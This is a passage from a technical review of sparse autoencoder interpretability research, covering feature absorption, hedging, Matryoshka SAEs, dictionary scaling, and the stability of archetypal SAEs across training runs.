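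Adding all the novel latents lowered the smaller SAE's error by almost 10%. The two SAEs' errors differ by about 18%, so the novel latents account for roughly half of the larger one's advantage. The rest comes from replacing old latents with better or narrower ones.

This is good evidence that the smaller dictionaries are incomplete. It is only indirect evidence about the largest, because stitching can reveal a gap only if a larger dictionary fills it. But the error fell at every doubling, from 2.72 at 768 latents to 1.14 at 98,304, with no sign of a size beyond which there was nothing to add. Templeton and colleagues describe their set of features as incomplete even with 34 million latents.

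The 43% figure depends on the threshold. When Leask and colleagues stitched two Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, they found that added latents began to raise the error at a similarity of about 0.4. Setting the threshold this way is reasonable because it ties "novel" to a measured effect. But two directions with a similarity of 0.4 share only 16% of their squared length, so a Gemma latent can count as a version of an old one even when the two look quite different. Still, results from both models support the qualitative conclusion that the larger dictionary adds information, mostly through latents with no close counterpart in the smaller one.

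### Why a larger dictionary learns blue squares

Some reconstruction latents in the larger SAEs closely matched several latents in the smaller one, as if each were a combination of them. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents objects of three colours (red, green and blue) and three shapes (circle, square and triangle). An SAE with six latents can learn one for each colour and one for each shape, so "blue" and "square" are both active on a blue square. An SAE with nine latents can instead learn one for each combination, and then only "blue square" is active.

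Both SAEs can reconstruct the object perfectly, so the choice between separate and combined latents depends on the sparsity penalty, as it did for the activation (3, 4) in the first section. Suppose the colour and shape directions are perpendicular and each has a strength of 1. The six-latent SAE uses two active latents whose activations sum to 2, so its L1 penalty is 2λ. The nine-latent SAE uses one, which points halfway between the two directions and has an activation of √2, so its penalty is about 1.41λ. A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty, but combining the two latents lets it use another of its k active latents for something else.

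The loss is therefore lower for the combinations, even if colour and shape vary independently and the nine latents contain no more information than the six. The combinations are also less convenient for a researcher interested in blue things, who has to find three latents and add them up. An SAE with only six latents couldn't learn all nine combinations, because three of them would have no latent. With ten colours and ten shapes, there would be 20 separate latents and 100 combinations. A dictionary of intermediate size might learn the 20 and only the most common combinations. This can cause a fault called absorption, in which the "blue" latent is inactive on blue squares.

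Reconstruction error limits this merging. If the blue is twice as strong as the square, the activation is (2, 1), and the closest the combined latent can get is (1.5, 1.5), a squared error of 0.5. The combined latent therefore lowers the total loss only if λ is large enough. Properties that vary in strength independently are less likely to merge.

The example also shows a weakness in how latents are classified. "Blue square" has a similarity of 0.707 to each of its parts, just above the threshold of 0.7. A latent that combined three equal parts, such as "large blue square", would have a similarity of 0.58 to each and would count as novel, although the smaller SAE could already represent everything in it. Some of the 657 novel latents may therefore be combinations of old features, though probably only a minority, since adding such a combination would raise the error and most novel latents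 lowered it.

### Taking latents apart

Leask and colleagues tested whether the latents of a large dictionary have smaller parts by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the first SAE's decoder directions instead of a language model's activations. The meta-SAE is trained to reconstruct each decoder direction as a sum of a few directions of its own, called meta-latents.

Leask and colleagues trained a BatchTopK meta-SAE on the decoder directions of the GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents, of which about four were active on each latent. Because 49,152 examples are very few for training an SAE, they went through the data 2,000 times. The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance of the decoder directions.

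GPT-4o-mini described each latent from text that activated it, then described each meta-latent from what its latents had in common. The next table shows three of the decompositions.

| Latent | Meta-latents |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | famous people; science and scientists; words starting with a capital E; electricity; German; astronomy and space |
| Rugby | Ireland; leagues in sport; sporting activities; words that begin with R |
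| Android operating system | mobile phones; operating systems; Californian cities |

To test the descriptions, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of one latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent from five candidates. It picked correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The four wrong candidates were random, so the general topic would often be enough to identify the right one. For example, the descriptions "science" and "famous people" distinguish a latent for Einstein from one for rugby or Android, but not from one for Isaac Newton. A test with closely related wrong candidates would show whether the decomposition captures what is specific to a latent.

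The meta-latents also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of similar size. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest direction from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE became only slightly less accurate. So the parts that make up a large dictionary's latents are often close to latents in a small dictionary, which supports the blue-square account.

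### Does Einstein have parts?

Leask and colleagues conclude that the latents of larger SAEs are often not atomic. The 55% of variance explained is well above chance. In 768 dimensions, the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain about 5% of another random direction. Fitting the directions to the data would raise that figure, but it would stay far below 55%, so the decoder directions must share a lot of structure.

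The missing 45% leaves some doubt about the decomposition, because a reconstruction that recovers 55% of a direction's squared length is still about 42 degrees away from it, a similarity of 0.74. By the usual threshold, the typical latent rebuilt from its parts would barely count as the same feature. Using more active meta-latents would reduce the gap, but the decomposition would mean less, since enough meta-latents can rebuild any direction.

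The missing part of the Einstein latent may also be the important part. Max Planck was a famous German scientist too, so a network that stores different facts about the two men must represent them differently. "Words starting with a capital E" would help distinguish them, but that is a property of the spelling. If the missing part is specific to Einstein, the latent may be a feature in its own right that overlaps with several related ones.

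Such overlap is to be expected if, as Bricken and colleagues suggest, features with similar effects on a model's predictions end up with similar directions. Many of the same words are likely to come next in text about Einstein and in text about other scientists, so the features for Einstein and for other scientists would have similar directions even if the network never built either from a "scientist" part. Some of the parts in the table look more like associations than ingredients, such as Ireland for rugby and Californian cities for Android. Connecting these topics can help a model predict text.

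The meta-SAE takes only the dictionary as input, so it can't show which parts GPT-2 uses. The LC-3b's published format table shows that NOT is a special case of XOR, but for a network, comparable evidence would have to come from an experiment. Researchers could remove the "German" direction from activations at Einstein's name and check whether GPT-2 gets worse at predicting his nationality but still predicts that he was a physicist. If changing each part separately has a separate effect, the network probably uses them as separate parts.

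The case that latents aren't atomic is therefore weaker than the case that dictionaries are incomplete. Leask and colleagues do show that researchers can't assume the latents of a large SAE are indivisible. The blue-square argument alone establishes this, because it shows that an SAE may learn combinations even when the network represents the parts separately. It is still unclear whether this happened with Einstein.

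Leask and colleagues say they don't know whether canonical units exist. They advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose the one that suits the task. Their tests show that this is necessary. They used a single latent to classify text in eight datasets, for example by language or the sentiment of a product review, and found no consistent relationship between dictionary size and accuracy. They also removed the latents most closely linked to one concept and checked whether a classifier for that concept failed while classifiers for other concepts kept working. Larger dictionaries tended to do worse on this test, though not at every increase in size. A concept spread over more latents may be harder to remove by deleting a limited number of them.

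### Recovery in a model of molecules

Varadi, Marosi and Antal (2025), in *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers*, made the comparison in the other direction, measuring how many of a smaller dictionary's latents reappear in a larger one. They trained ReLU SAEs on each layer of a six-layer transformer that generates drug-like molecules as strings of symbols. They counted a latent as recovered if its similarity to some latent in the larger dictionary was above 0.9, a much stricter threshold than 0.7.

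| Layer | 2,048 to 4,096 latents | 4,096 to 8,192 latents | 2,048 to 8,192 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.3% | 22.7% | 46.6% |
| 1 | 79.3% | 82.0% | 71.8% |
| 2 | 68.0% | 74.2% | 49.2% |
| 3 | 58.0% | 65.2% | 38.4% |
| 4 | 45.1% | 60.7% | 27.3% |
| 5 | 35.1% | 52.8% | 26.7% |

Varadi and colleagues' summary of layers 3 to 5, a mean similarity of about 0.90 and a recovery of 55–65%, fits only the step from 4,096 to 8,192 latents. When the dictionary became four times as large, recovery in these layers was 27–38% and mean similarity was 0.77–0.86.

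In layers 3 and 4, the losses compound almost as if each doubling removed latents at random. In layer 3, 58.0% of 65.2% is 37.8%, close to the measured 38.4%. Latents that survived one doubling were apparently no more likely than others to survive the next, so these layers show little sign of a core of latents that persists as the dictionary grows. But recovery from 4,096 to 8,192 was higher than from 2,048 to 4,096 in every layer except layer 0, so the dictionaries may be changing less as they grow. Dead latents could explain the exception in layer 0, which probably needs few latents because it handles little more than individual symbols.

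The comparison doesn't include two dictionaries of the same size, so some of the loss may come from different starting weights. Varadi and colleagues found better recovery at larger sizes, while Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between seeds. Nearest-neighbour matching favours larger dictionaries, which may explain the difference.

A further test suggests that narrower latents are not always better. A molecule can be written as different strings, depending on the starting atom. Varadi and colleagues gave the transformer two strings for each molecule and measured how much the sets of active latents overlapped, from 0 for no shared latents to 1 for identical sets. In layer 5, the overlap fell from 0.60 with 2,048 latents to 0.33 with 4,096 and 0.22 with 8,192. The larger dictionaries' latents in that layer depended more on how the molecule was written and less on the molecule itself, but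 in layers 0 to 2 the overlap rose with dictionary size. The transformer had seen only one string for each molecule in training, so some of the difference may come from the transformer rather than the SAEs.

### Dictionaries that fill up on one feature

A larger dictionary might even spend most of its new latents on features it already has. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out when this would happen. They treat training as the problem of dividing N latents among the network's features so as to make the total loss as small as possible. If feature i occurs with frequency pᵢ and receives nᵢ latents, the loss is

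Σ pᵢL(nᵢ)

where L(n) is the loss that remains on a feature after n latents.

If every feature is a single direction, a second latent for the same feature brings no benefit. The best use of N latents is then to give one to each of the N most common features. A larger dictionary only adds rarer features, much as Templeton and colleagues observed.

The result changes if some features are manifolds, such as the circle of times of day in the previous section. Four latents at right angles can reconstruct every point on a circle, but a point halfway between two of them needs activations that sum to 1.41. The largest sum falls to 1.08 with eight latents and 1.01 with 24, so each new latent lowers the sparsity penalty a little. If the circle appears often enough in the data, adding a latent to it can reduce the loss more than adding a first latent for some rare feature. The circle also has no smallest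 unit, so using five latents to divide the day into stretches of 4.8 hours is no more or less correct than using 24 to divide it into single hours.

Michaud and colleagues assume that the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the loss on each feature is proportional to n^−β. A high α means that features quickly become rare, and a low β means that extra latents keep paying off slowly. If α is smaller than β, the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller than α, it grows only as

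N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as large finds only five times as many features. In one simulation, Michaud and colleagues made the most common feature a manifold and all the others single directions. A dictionary of 100 million latents found 3 million features, so about 97 million latents went to the manifold.

Nobody knows the values of α and β for a real language model. Michaud and colleagues plotted how often the latents of two Gemma Scope SAEs are active and measured slopes of −0.74 and −0.57, from which they suggest an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But their own formula gives a slope of −(1+α), which would make α negative, so this estimate is doubtful. A more speculative estimate of α, based on how quickly language models improve with size, is 0.07 to 0.34. To estimate β, they trained SAEs on artificial manifolds. On the surfaces of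 spheres with six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05, low enough to cause the problem.

The problem disappeared when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, as they would if a concept could vary in strength. The loss then stopped falling at about two latents per dimension. This may be because each latent has a fixed cut-off, so a latent that is active on only one stretch of a circle at one strength also becomes active on neighbouring stretches at a higher strength. Michaud and colleagues think varying strength is the more realistic case and gives the best argument that manifolds do not ruin large dictionaries, but they leave the question open.

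Michaud and colleagues also checked whether latents crowd together in real dictionaries. If many latents tile a low-dimensional manifold, neighbouring latents must be nearly parallel. The 24 latents on the circle, for example, have a similarity of 0.97 to their neighbours. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, few latents had such close neighbours. Some of the SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a similarity above 0.97, but in the one where they examined these pairs, the neighbour was always dead. Bhalla and colleagues found that Llama's SAEs use more latents on a manifold than it has dimensions. The two results are compatible, because a few dozen latents would be enough for that and would take up little of a large dictionary.

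## Chanin and colleagues: general features with gaps

A large dictionary often has both a general latent and narrower latents for special cases, and the narrower ones can make the general one unreliable. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe a latent that seems to mean "starts with S". It is active on most words that start with S but not on "short", because a separate latent for "short" has taken over the general latent's direction on that word. They coined the term "absorption" for this fault, which also affected the "blue" latent in the previous section.

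### The first-letter experiment

People agree on the first letter of a word, though they may disagree about whether a sentence is formal or sarcastic. A language model receives each token as a single unit, so it has to learn spelling. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B a few examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by "dog has the first letter:". They then took the residual stream activation at "dog".

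To find out what this activation contains, they trained a linear probe for each letter. A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activation's numbers. They then compared each probe with the SAE latent whose encoder row was most similar to it, using words the probe had not been trained on. They tested the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and none did as well as the probes. With a low L0, the latents were usually right when active but missed many words. With a high L0, they missed few words but were often active on the wrong ones.

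In one of these SAEs, for layer 3, latent 6510 is a "starts with S" latent with an F1 score of 0.81. It is inactive on "short", where latent 1085, which responds to variants of that word, is active instead. Latent 1085 has a similarity of 0.12 to the probe for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it is about five times as strongly active, so it contributes a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

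Chanin and colleagues then set each latent's activation on "short" to zero and measured how much Gemma's preference for the answer S fell. Latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. When they removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 before zeroing it, the effect almost disappeared. This is good evidence that Gemma relies on the part of latent 1085 that stands for the first letter rather than on the rest of its meaning.

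They turned this case into a general test. For each letter, they found the latent or small group of latents that best identified it, adding another latent only if it raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. They then looked for words that the probe classified correctly but on which all these latents were inactive. Such a word counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect on the answer meets two conditions. Its similarity to the probe must be above 0.025, and its effect must exceed the runner-up's by at least 1.0 on the scale of the model's output scores. The absorption rate is

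absorption rate = absorbed words / words the probe classifies correctly

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including ReLU and TopK SAEs they trained on other models. In Gemma Scope, the absorption rate was higher in larger dictionaries and in SAEs with a lower L0. The measured rate is probably an underestimate, because the test misses words on which the general latent is only weakened and words on which several latents share the missing direction. The test also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma's 26 layers, because by then the model has moved the first-letter information to a later token.

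Absorption is more harmful than ordinary feature splitting. In one SAE, splitting gave one latent for capitalized words starting with L and another for lowercase ones. Both labels are accurate, and a researcher who wants all the L words can combine the two latents. Absorption can leave a latent that fires on every S word except "short" and some others, and no similarly simple label describes it accurately.

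### Why a gap lowers the loss

Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and w the direction for the word "short", and suppose they are perpendicular unit vectors. The activation on "short" is then s + w, and the activation on a word that starts with S but has no latent of its own is just s.

An SAE with one latent for s and one for w can lower its loss in the same way as in the blue square example. If a latent that points along s + w replaces the one for w, the L1 penalty on "short" falls from 2 to 1.41 and the number of active latents falls from two to one. The SAE still needs the s latent for the other S words, but that latent must now be inactive on "short", because otherwise the reconstruction would contain s twice.

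This can happen if the general latent's encoder row changes from s to s − w. The new row's dot product with s is 1, so the latent stays active on other S words. Its dot product with s + w is 1 − 1 = 0, so the latent is inactive on "short". The latent's decoder column is still exactly s, so a researcher who looks only at the decoder would see a "starts with S" direction and no sign of the exception.

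Chanin and colleagues prove that partial steps also help. If the encoder row is s − δw, with δ between 0 and 1, the general latent has an activation of 1 − δ on "short" and the other latent supplies the rest. Their proof lets the other latent's decoder column grow longer than one, so the cost falls from 2 to 1. With columns held at length one, the cost is

1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)

which still falls all the way from 2 to 1.41. Training therefore has a reason to increase the absorption at every step, and reconstruction doesn't suffer.

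In an artificial test with four features, the SAE recovered all of them when they occurred independently. When one feature could occur only together with another, the SAE learned this pattern of absorption. BatchTopK SAEs also learned it, although they use no L1 penalty.

The gap can be partial when the two features vary in strength. In another test, the general latent had an activation of 0.22 when both features had a strength of 1, and it switched off when the general feature weakened to 0.75. Absorption also occurred when the hierarchy had occasional exceptions. When the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent's activation still dropped to 0.67 whenever both were present.

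The same calculation roughly fits the real "short" latent. If w is five times as strong as s, the merged direction has a similarity of 1/√26, or about 0.20, to s, which matches the ratio of one fifth that Chanin and colleagues measured. The L1 penalty falls from 6 to 5.1, a smaller relative reduction than in the earlier example.

### A label with unlisted exceptions

A latent labelled "starts with S" therefore means "starts with S, except on certain words". If it is inactive, the word may still start with S. Chanin and colleagues warn that this matters most when researchers rely on a latent to track something like bias or deceptive behaviour.

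The usual methods for writing and checking labels are unlikely to find the exceptions. A language model writes the description from passages on which the latent is active, and "short" is never in them. A detection test also includes inactive passages, but if these are a random sample of text, few will contain an absorbed word. For first letters, one could run every word through the SAE and publish the exceptions with the label. That isn't possible for a concept whose instances nobody can list, and a probe for such a concept needs labelled examples.

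Larger dictionaries have higher absorption rates, so at least the number of exceptions also depends on dictionary size. Comparing decoder directions alone would not reveal this, because absorption leaves the general latent's decoder column unchanged. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that, in one family of SAEs, 73% of the latents in a dictionary of 4,096 had matches in all the larger dictionaries. Such a latent could keep its match at every size while acquiring more exceptions.

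There seems to be no direct evidence on whether the exceptions change with the seed. Chanin and colleagues found that the affected letters varied widely across Gemma Scope SAEs, but those SAEs differ in layer, size and sparsity. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that all the SAEs in the collection started from the same seed, so comparing them can't show an effect of the seed. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained SAEs with ten seeds for each of several settings, but they report only the absorption rate, not the absorbed words.

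The exceptions probably differ between seeds. A word can absorb the general direction only if it has its own latent, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that the latents that don't recur often respond to spelling and word fragments. If one run has a latent for "short" and another has one for "shelf", their "starts with S" latents will have different gaps. Listing the absorbed words for each of the ten seeds would settle the question and take little work.

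### Is absorption behind the differences between seeds?

Paulo and Belrose argue that absorption is not the main cause. According to a benchmark they cite, absorption increases when fewer latents are active and when training lasts longer, but both changes raised the overlap in their own experiments. Only dictionary size fits the view that absorption is the main cause, since larger dictionaries have more absorption and less overlap.

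But the evidence on size is hard to interpret. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, the share of latents with a match in a second seed fell from 91.8% with 512 latents to 87.0% with 4,096 and 54.5% with 32,768. The largest SAEs also had twice as many active latents per input, which by itself tends to lower the overlap. Undertraining and the greater number of rare features would also lower the overlap in larger dictionaries, even without absorption.

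Paulo and Belrose acknowledge a weakness in their argument. They found no absorption in their own SAEs, which they trained on the output of an MLP, but the available test was developed mostly on the residual stream. An MLP's output is only what one block adds to the residual stream, so the first letter of a word may not be in it, and the test would then find nothing even if other general features had gaps. Their argument therefore combines a trend in absorption measured on some SAEs with a trend in overlap measured on others. Absorption could also still make a smaller contribution to the differences between seeds, because raising k could reduce absorption and still lower the overlap if the extra ways of building the same sum mattered more.

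The geometry of absorption gives a better reason to agree with them. If "short" is five times as strong as "starts with S", absorbing the general direction rotates the decoder column for "short" by only 11 degrees, leaving it with a cosine similarity of 0.98 to its original direction. The general latent's column doesn't move. Absorption could therefore hardly lower a matched pair's similarity to 0.1 or 0.3, the values found for most unpaired latents.

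It has more effect on encoders. To be inactive on "short", the general latent's row needs a component of −0.2 along w. Suppose two runs each have m exceptions of this strength, with none in common and all in perpendicular directions. The similarity between the two rows is then

1 / (1 + 0.04m)

This is 0.96 for one exception and 0.71 for ten, and falls below 0.7 at eleven. Paulo and Belrose's rule would then leave the latent unpaired, although its decoder column matches perfectly. But they found that encoder and decoder similarities were strongly correlated, and that both were usually low when the two matchings disagreed. So absorption may account for some unpaired latents, but probably not for many. It is more likely that the seed affects absorption, by determining which words get their own latents and therefore where the gaps are.

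### Matryoshka SAEs and the cost of closing the gaps

The best-known remedy is the Matryoshka SAE, named after nested Russian dolls, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues introduced in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). They train several dictionaries of increasing size inside one another. The smallest might consist of the first 128 latents, the next of the first 512, and so on. Each has to reconstruct the activation using only its own latents, and the loss is the sum over all the sizes:

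Σ over m of (‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + λSₘ)

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents and Sₘ is their sparsity penalty.

Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the latent for s but not the one for "short". If the general latent is active on "short", the small dictionary's reconstruction lacks only w, for a squared error of 1. If it is inactive, the reconstruction also lacks s and the error is 2. With an L1 penalty, leaving the general latent inactive would reduce the penalty by λ in the small dictionary and 0.59λ in the full one, so the gap lowers the total loss only if λ is above 0.63. Training therefore tends to keep general latents active, at least those in a dictionary too small to contain their special cases.

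The smaller dictionaries have a different problem, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso call feature hedging. A dictionary with a latent for s but none for w can reduce its error by mixing some w into the latent for s. Suppose "short" makes up a fifth of S words and both directions have a strength of 1. A latent that points exactly along s leaves an average squared error of 0.20 on S words. The best direction is about 13 degrees from s, contains 0.24 as much w as s, and lowers the error to 0.15. When Chanin and colleagues trained a single latent on artificial data with these proportions, it contained about a quarter as much of the specific feature as of the general one. A stronger L1 penalty did not help, because the mixed latent is active on exactly the same inputs as one along s alone.

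Hedging can also occur without a hierarchy. A latent for one feature may include a positive component of another feature if the two tend to occur together, or a negative component if they tend to occur apart.

To measure hedging in real SAEs, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. They checked how far the old decoder columns moved along the new latents' directions, compared with random directions and with an SAE that continued training without new latents. If the old latents had contained parts of the missing features, they should lose those parts once the features had their own latents. On Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much worse in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but it still occurred at 65,536. In one example, the researchers added a single latent, which learned to respond to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of this direction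 responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link style sheets.

A smaller dictionary has less absorption but more hedging, and no size avoids both. Hedging also changes the decoder column, so the same feature can look different in two dictionaries of different sizes.

Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging, because their inner dictionaries are narrow. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso tried to balance the two faults by giving the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss. Hedging adds some of w to the general latent's encoder row and absorption subtracts some, so with the right weight they can cancel out. On Gemma 2 2B, the researchers trained SAEs with five nested sizes from 128 to 32,768 and gave each size 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. These SAEs did better than both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on several tests and still had little absorption.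 Heavier inner weights did better on one test of removing unwanted concepts, and the researchers could not explain why. They also showed that a single weight can't always cancel both faults for every feature.

Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) build the hierarchy in more directly. In *Tree SAE*, they link parent and child latents through both activations and reconstructions, and report that this finds more true parent-child pairs. But in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) tested current SAEs on vision models and found that absorption still damaged the hierarchies, both as complete gaps and in a gradual, "soft" form. Comparing such results takes some care because *HiPACE* (2026) uses "absorption" for nearly the opposite fault, in which a shared direction for fruit replaces separate latents for apples, bananas and pears.

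*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nested training keeps the early latents general but does not ensure that the same latents appear in another run or at another sparsity level.

### The wrong number of active latents

*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that choosing the wrong L0 can also make a sparse autoencoder learn incorrect features.

This can happen even when the dictionary has a latent for every feature. For example, suppose a network represents legal text and French text with two perpendicular directions, each with strength 1. Suppose also that English legal passages, ordinary French passages and French legal passages are equally common. A TopK SAE with two latents and k = 2 can represent all three perfectly. With k = 1, it can use only one latent on French legal passages. If the two latents point along the two features, the squared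 error on those passages is 1, which makes the average over all passages 0.33.

The SAE can do better by keeping the legal latent as it is and tilting the French one 32 degrees towards it. The tilted latent handles both ordinary French and French legal text, and the average error falls to 0.13. But the legal latent is now inactive on French legal text. The reverse solution, with a tilted legal latent and a gap in the French one, has the same loss, so which one a run learns could depend on the seed.

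If two runs learn opposite versions, both pairs of latents have a similarity of 0.85. This is above the usual threshold of 0.7, so the runs count as sharing all their features, even though only one run has a legal latent that is active on French legal text.

Lowering k makes TopK runs agree more with each other, but it can also leave gaps in the features they learn. Choosing k only to make the dictionary repeatable therefore risks making its general labels less reliable.

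## Archetypal dictionaries: agreement that came from a shared start

Two trained SAEs may agree because the data led both to the same dictionary, or because both started with the same one. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) proposed an SAE design for vision models that was meant to fix instability. They reported an average similarity of 0.93 between runs, against 0.54 for TopK SAEs. In June 2026, Brzozowski and Chung pointed out that the archetypal runs had started training with identical decoder dictionaries.

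### Directions built from data

An ordinary SAE can learn decoder directions anywhere in activation space. Fel and colleagues instead build each direction out of real activations. They first run k-means, an algorithm that sorts activations into clusters and represents each cluster by its average, called a centroid. The dictionary is then

D = WC + Λ

In this formula, each row of D, rather than each column, is a decoder direction. C is the fixed list of centroids. The weights in each row of W are never negative and add up to one, so each row of WC is a weighted average of centroids. Λ adds a small correction to each direction, no longer than a set limit δ. Training adjusts W and Λ.

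Suppose there are three centroids, (4, 0), (0, 4) and (4, 4). Weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give the direction (2, 2). No choice of weights gives (−1, 0), because no centroid has a negative coordinate. The possible averages fill the triangle between the three centroids, called their convex hull. The idea comes from archetypal analysis, which Cutler and Breiman introduced in 1994 to describe data as mixtures of extreme examples.

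Fel and colleagues expected runs to agree because directions could no longer move away from the data. They split the training update for an ordinary dictionary into two parts. One pulls each direction towards the activations on which its latent is active, while the other depends on the current directions, and therefore on their random starting values. This argument is incomplete because the starting weights also influence which latents are active, so the seed affects the pull towards the data as well. Two runs can also learn different directions within the same hull.

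They also prove a bound on the distance between two archetypal dictionaries with k latents. If the data matrices A and A′ differ by at most ε, then

‖D − D′‖ ≤ √k ε + 2√k min(‖A‖, ‖A′‖)

where ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. With identical data, ε is zero but the bound is still 2√k‖A‖, which is enormous for millions of activations. Any two dictionaries whose k directions have length one are at most 2√k apart, whether they are archetypal or not. The bound therefore gives no reason to expect two seeds to agree.

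On some data, the hull allows every direction. Fel and colleagues report that they standardized the activations, which makes their mean zero. The centroids, weighted by cluster size, then also average to zero. If they spread across every dimension, the origin lies inside the hull, and the hull contains at least a short vector in every direction. A latent can make up for a short vector with a larger activation.

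The experiments nevertheless seemed to support the design. Fel and colleagues trained dictionaries of 2,000 latents on the activations of DINOv2, a vision model, for ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs. They calculated stability the same way as Song and colleagues' PW-MCC, averaged over four runs.

| Method | Stability | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxed archetypal SAE (with Λ) | 0.927 | 89.3% |
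| ReLU SAE with L1 penalty | 0.710 | 83.9% |
| TopK SAE | 0.542 | 89.5% |
| JumpReLU SAE | 0.539 | 89.9% |

The archetypal SAE reconstructed the activations almost as well as TopK and was far more stable. (ReLU was also more stable than TopK here, at some cost in reconstruction, as it was in Gerasimov and colleagues' runs on GPT-2.)

### Stability without stabilization

In Fel and colleagues' published code, W starts as the identity matrix and Λ starts at zero. Each latent's direction therefore starts as the centroid with the same index. All runs used the same centroids, so the distance between their dictionaries was zero at the start.

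Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, which is agreement between runs at the end of training, from stabilization, which is the convergence during training of runs that started with different dictionaries. Runs that share a starting dictionary can be stable without any stabilization, and comparing their final dictionaries won't reveal this.

Studies also differ in what they change between runs. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), the seed sets both an SAE's starting weights and the order of its training tokens. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) compares SAEs that start from different weights but train on the same documents. Most earlier studies changed only the starting weights. Brzozowski and Chung checked this for Song and colleagues' study by reading its code, which fixes the sequence of batches once and then gives each SAE its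 own seed.

| Study | Starting dictionary | Order of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Different | Same |
| Song and colleagues | Different | Same |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | Different | Same |
| *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* | Different | Different |
| Fel and colleagues, archetypal SAEs | Same | Different |

The archetypal runs had different encoder weights, but the stability score compares decoders, and the encoder affects the decoder only through training. The archetypal SAEs therefore avoided the main source of disagreement, while the TopK SAEs they were compared with did not.

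To test for stabilization, Brzozowski and Chung kept the centroids of archetypal SAEs fixed but initialized W and Λ at random for each run. They trained these SAEs and ordinary TopK SAEs on the residual stream of Pythia 160M for 50 million tokens, with 4,096 latents and k = 20. Throughout training, they measured the average distance (one minus cosine similarity) from each latent to its nearest neighbour in the other run.

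Archetypal SAEs do stabilize, but less than ordinary TopK SAEs. The archetypal runs started about 0.88 apart and ended about 0.35 apart, a drop of 0.53. The TopK runs ended about 0.17 apart. By the first section's formula for chance similarity, random dictionaries of this size are about 0.85 apart, which implies a drop of about 0.68 for the TopK runs. Brzozowski and Chung say that the archetypal runs converged at roughly half the rate of the TopK runs, but that describes the final distances better than how far the distances fell.

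The random start may have been a handicap, because a random average of thousands of centroids lies close to the overall mean, and the archetypal directions may therefore have started far from any useful position. A fairer test would rerun k-means with a new seed for each SAE, so that each run starts from a different set of real centroids. Brzozowski and Chung did not try this.

### Ordinary SAEs with the same starting centroids

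If the shared start caused the agreement, ordinary SAEs that share a start should agree more too. Brzozowski and Chung tested this with the archetypal paper's example code, which uses DINOv2 activations from pictures of rabbits. They repeated the test on Pythia 160M, again on the residual stream of layer 6. The distances in the next table come from one-to-one matching, so they can't be compared directly with the nearest-neighbour distances above. R² is the fraction of variance explained.

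| SAE | DINOv2: distance | DINOv2: R² | Pythia: distance | Pythia: R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, shared centroids | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| TopK, shared centroids | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

When the two SAEs started from the same centroids, the ordinary one was more stable than the archetypal one on both models and reconstructed the activations better. The archetypal constraint was therefore unnecessary for the agreement, and here reduced it. Brzozowski and Chung also switched off the constraint in the archetypal code and got exactly the same numbers as with the ordinary SAE started from the shared centroids. This confirms that the code works as intended but isn't separate evidence, because an archetypal SAE without its constraint is an ordinary SAE that starts from centroids.

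The reconstruction scores may be lower because the archetypal form is harder to train, at least with these settings. Brzozowski and Chung instead attribute the lower scores to the restriction on where directions can lie, but they subtracted the mean from the activations, so the hull probably didn't exclude any direction.

The archetypal runs in the table started at a distance of zero, so they must have drifted apart during training, reaching 0.170 on Pythia and 0.243 on DINOv2. Yet in the experiment that tracked distances over time, archetypal runs with a shared start stayed at about zero. The two Pythia experiments used different texts, training lengths and distance measures, and the paper doesn't explain which of these caused the different results.

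A distance of 0.243 is a similarity of 0.757, well below the 0.927 that Fel and colleagues originally reported. The ordinary SAE with shared centroids was much closer, at 0.932. This fits the view that the shared start produced the original result, although the data and settings differed.

### Activations far from the origin

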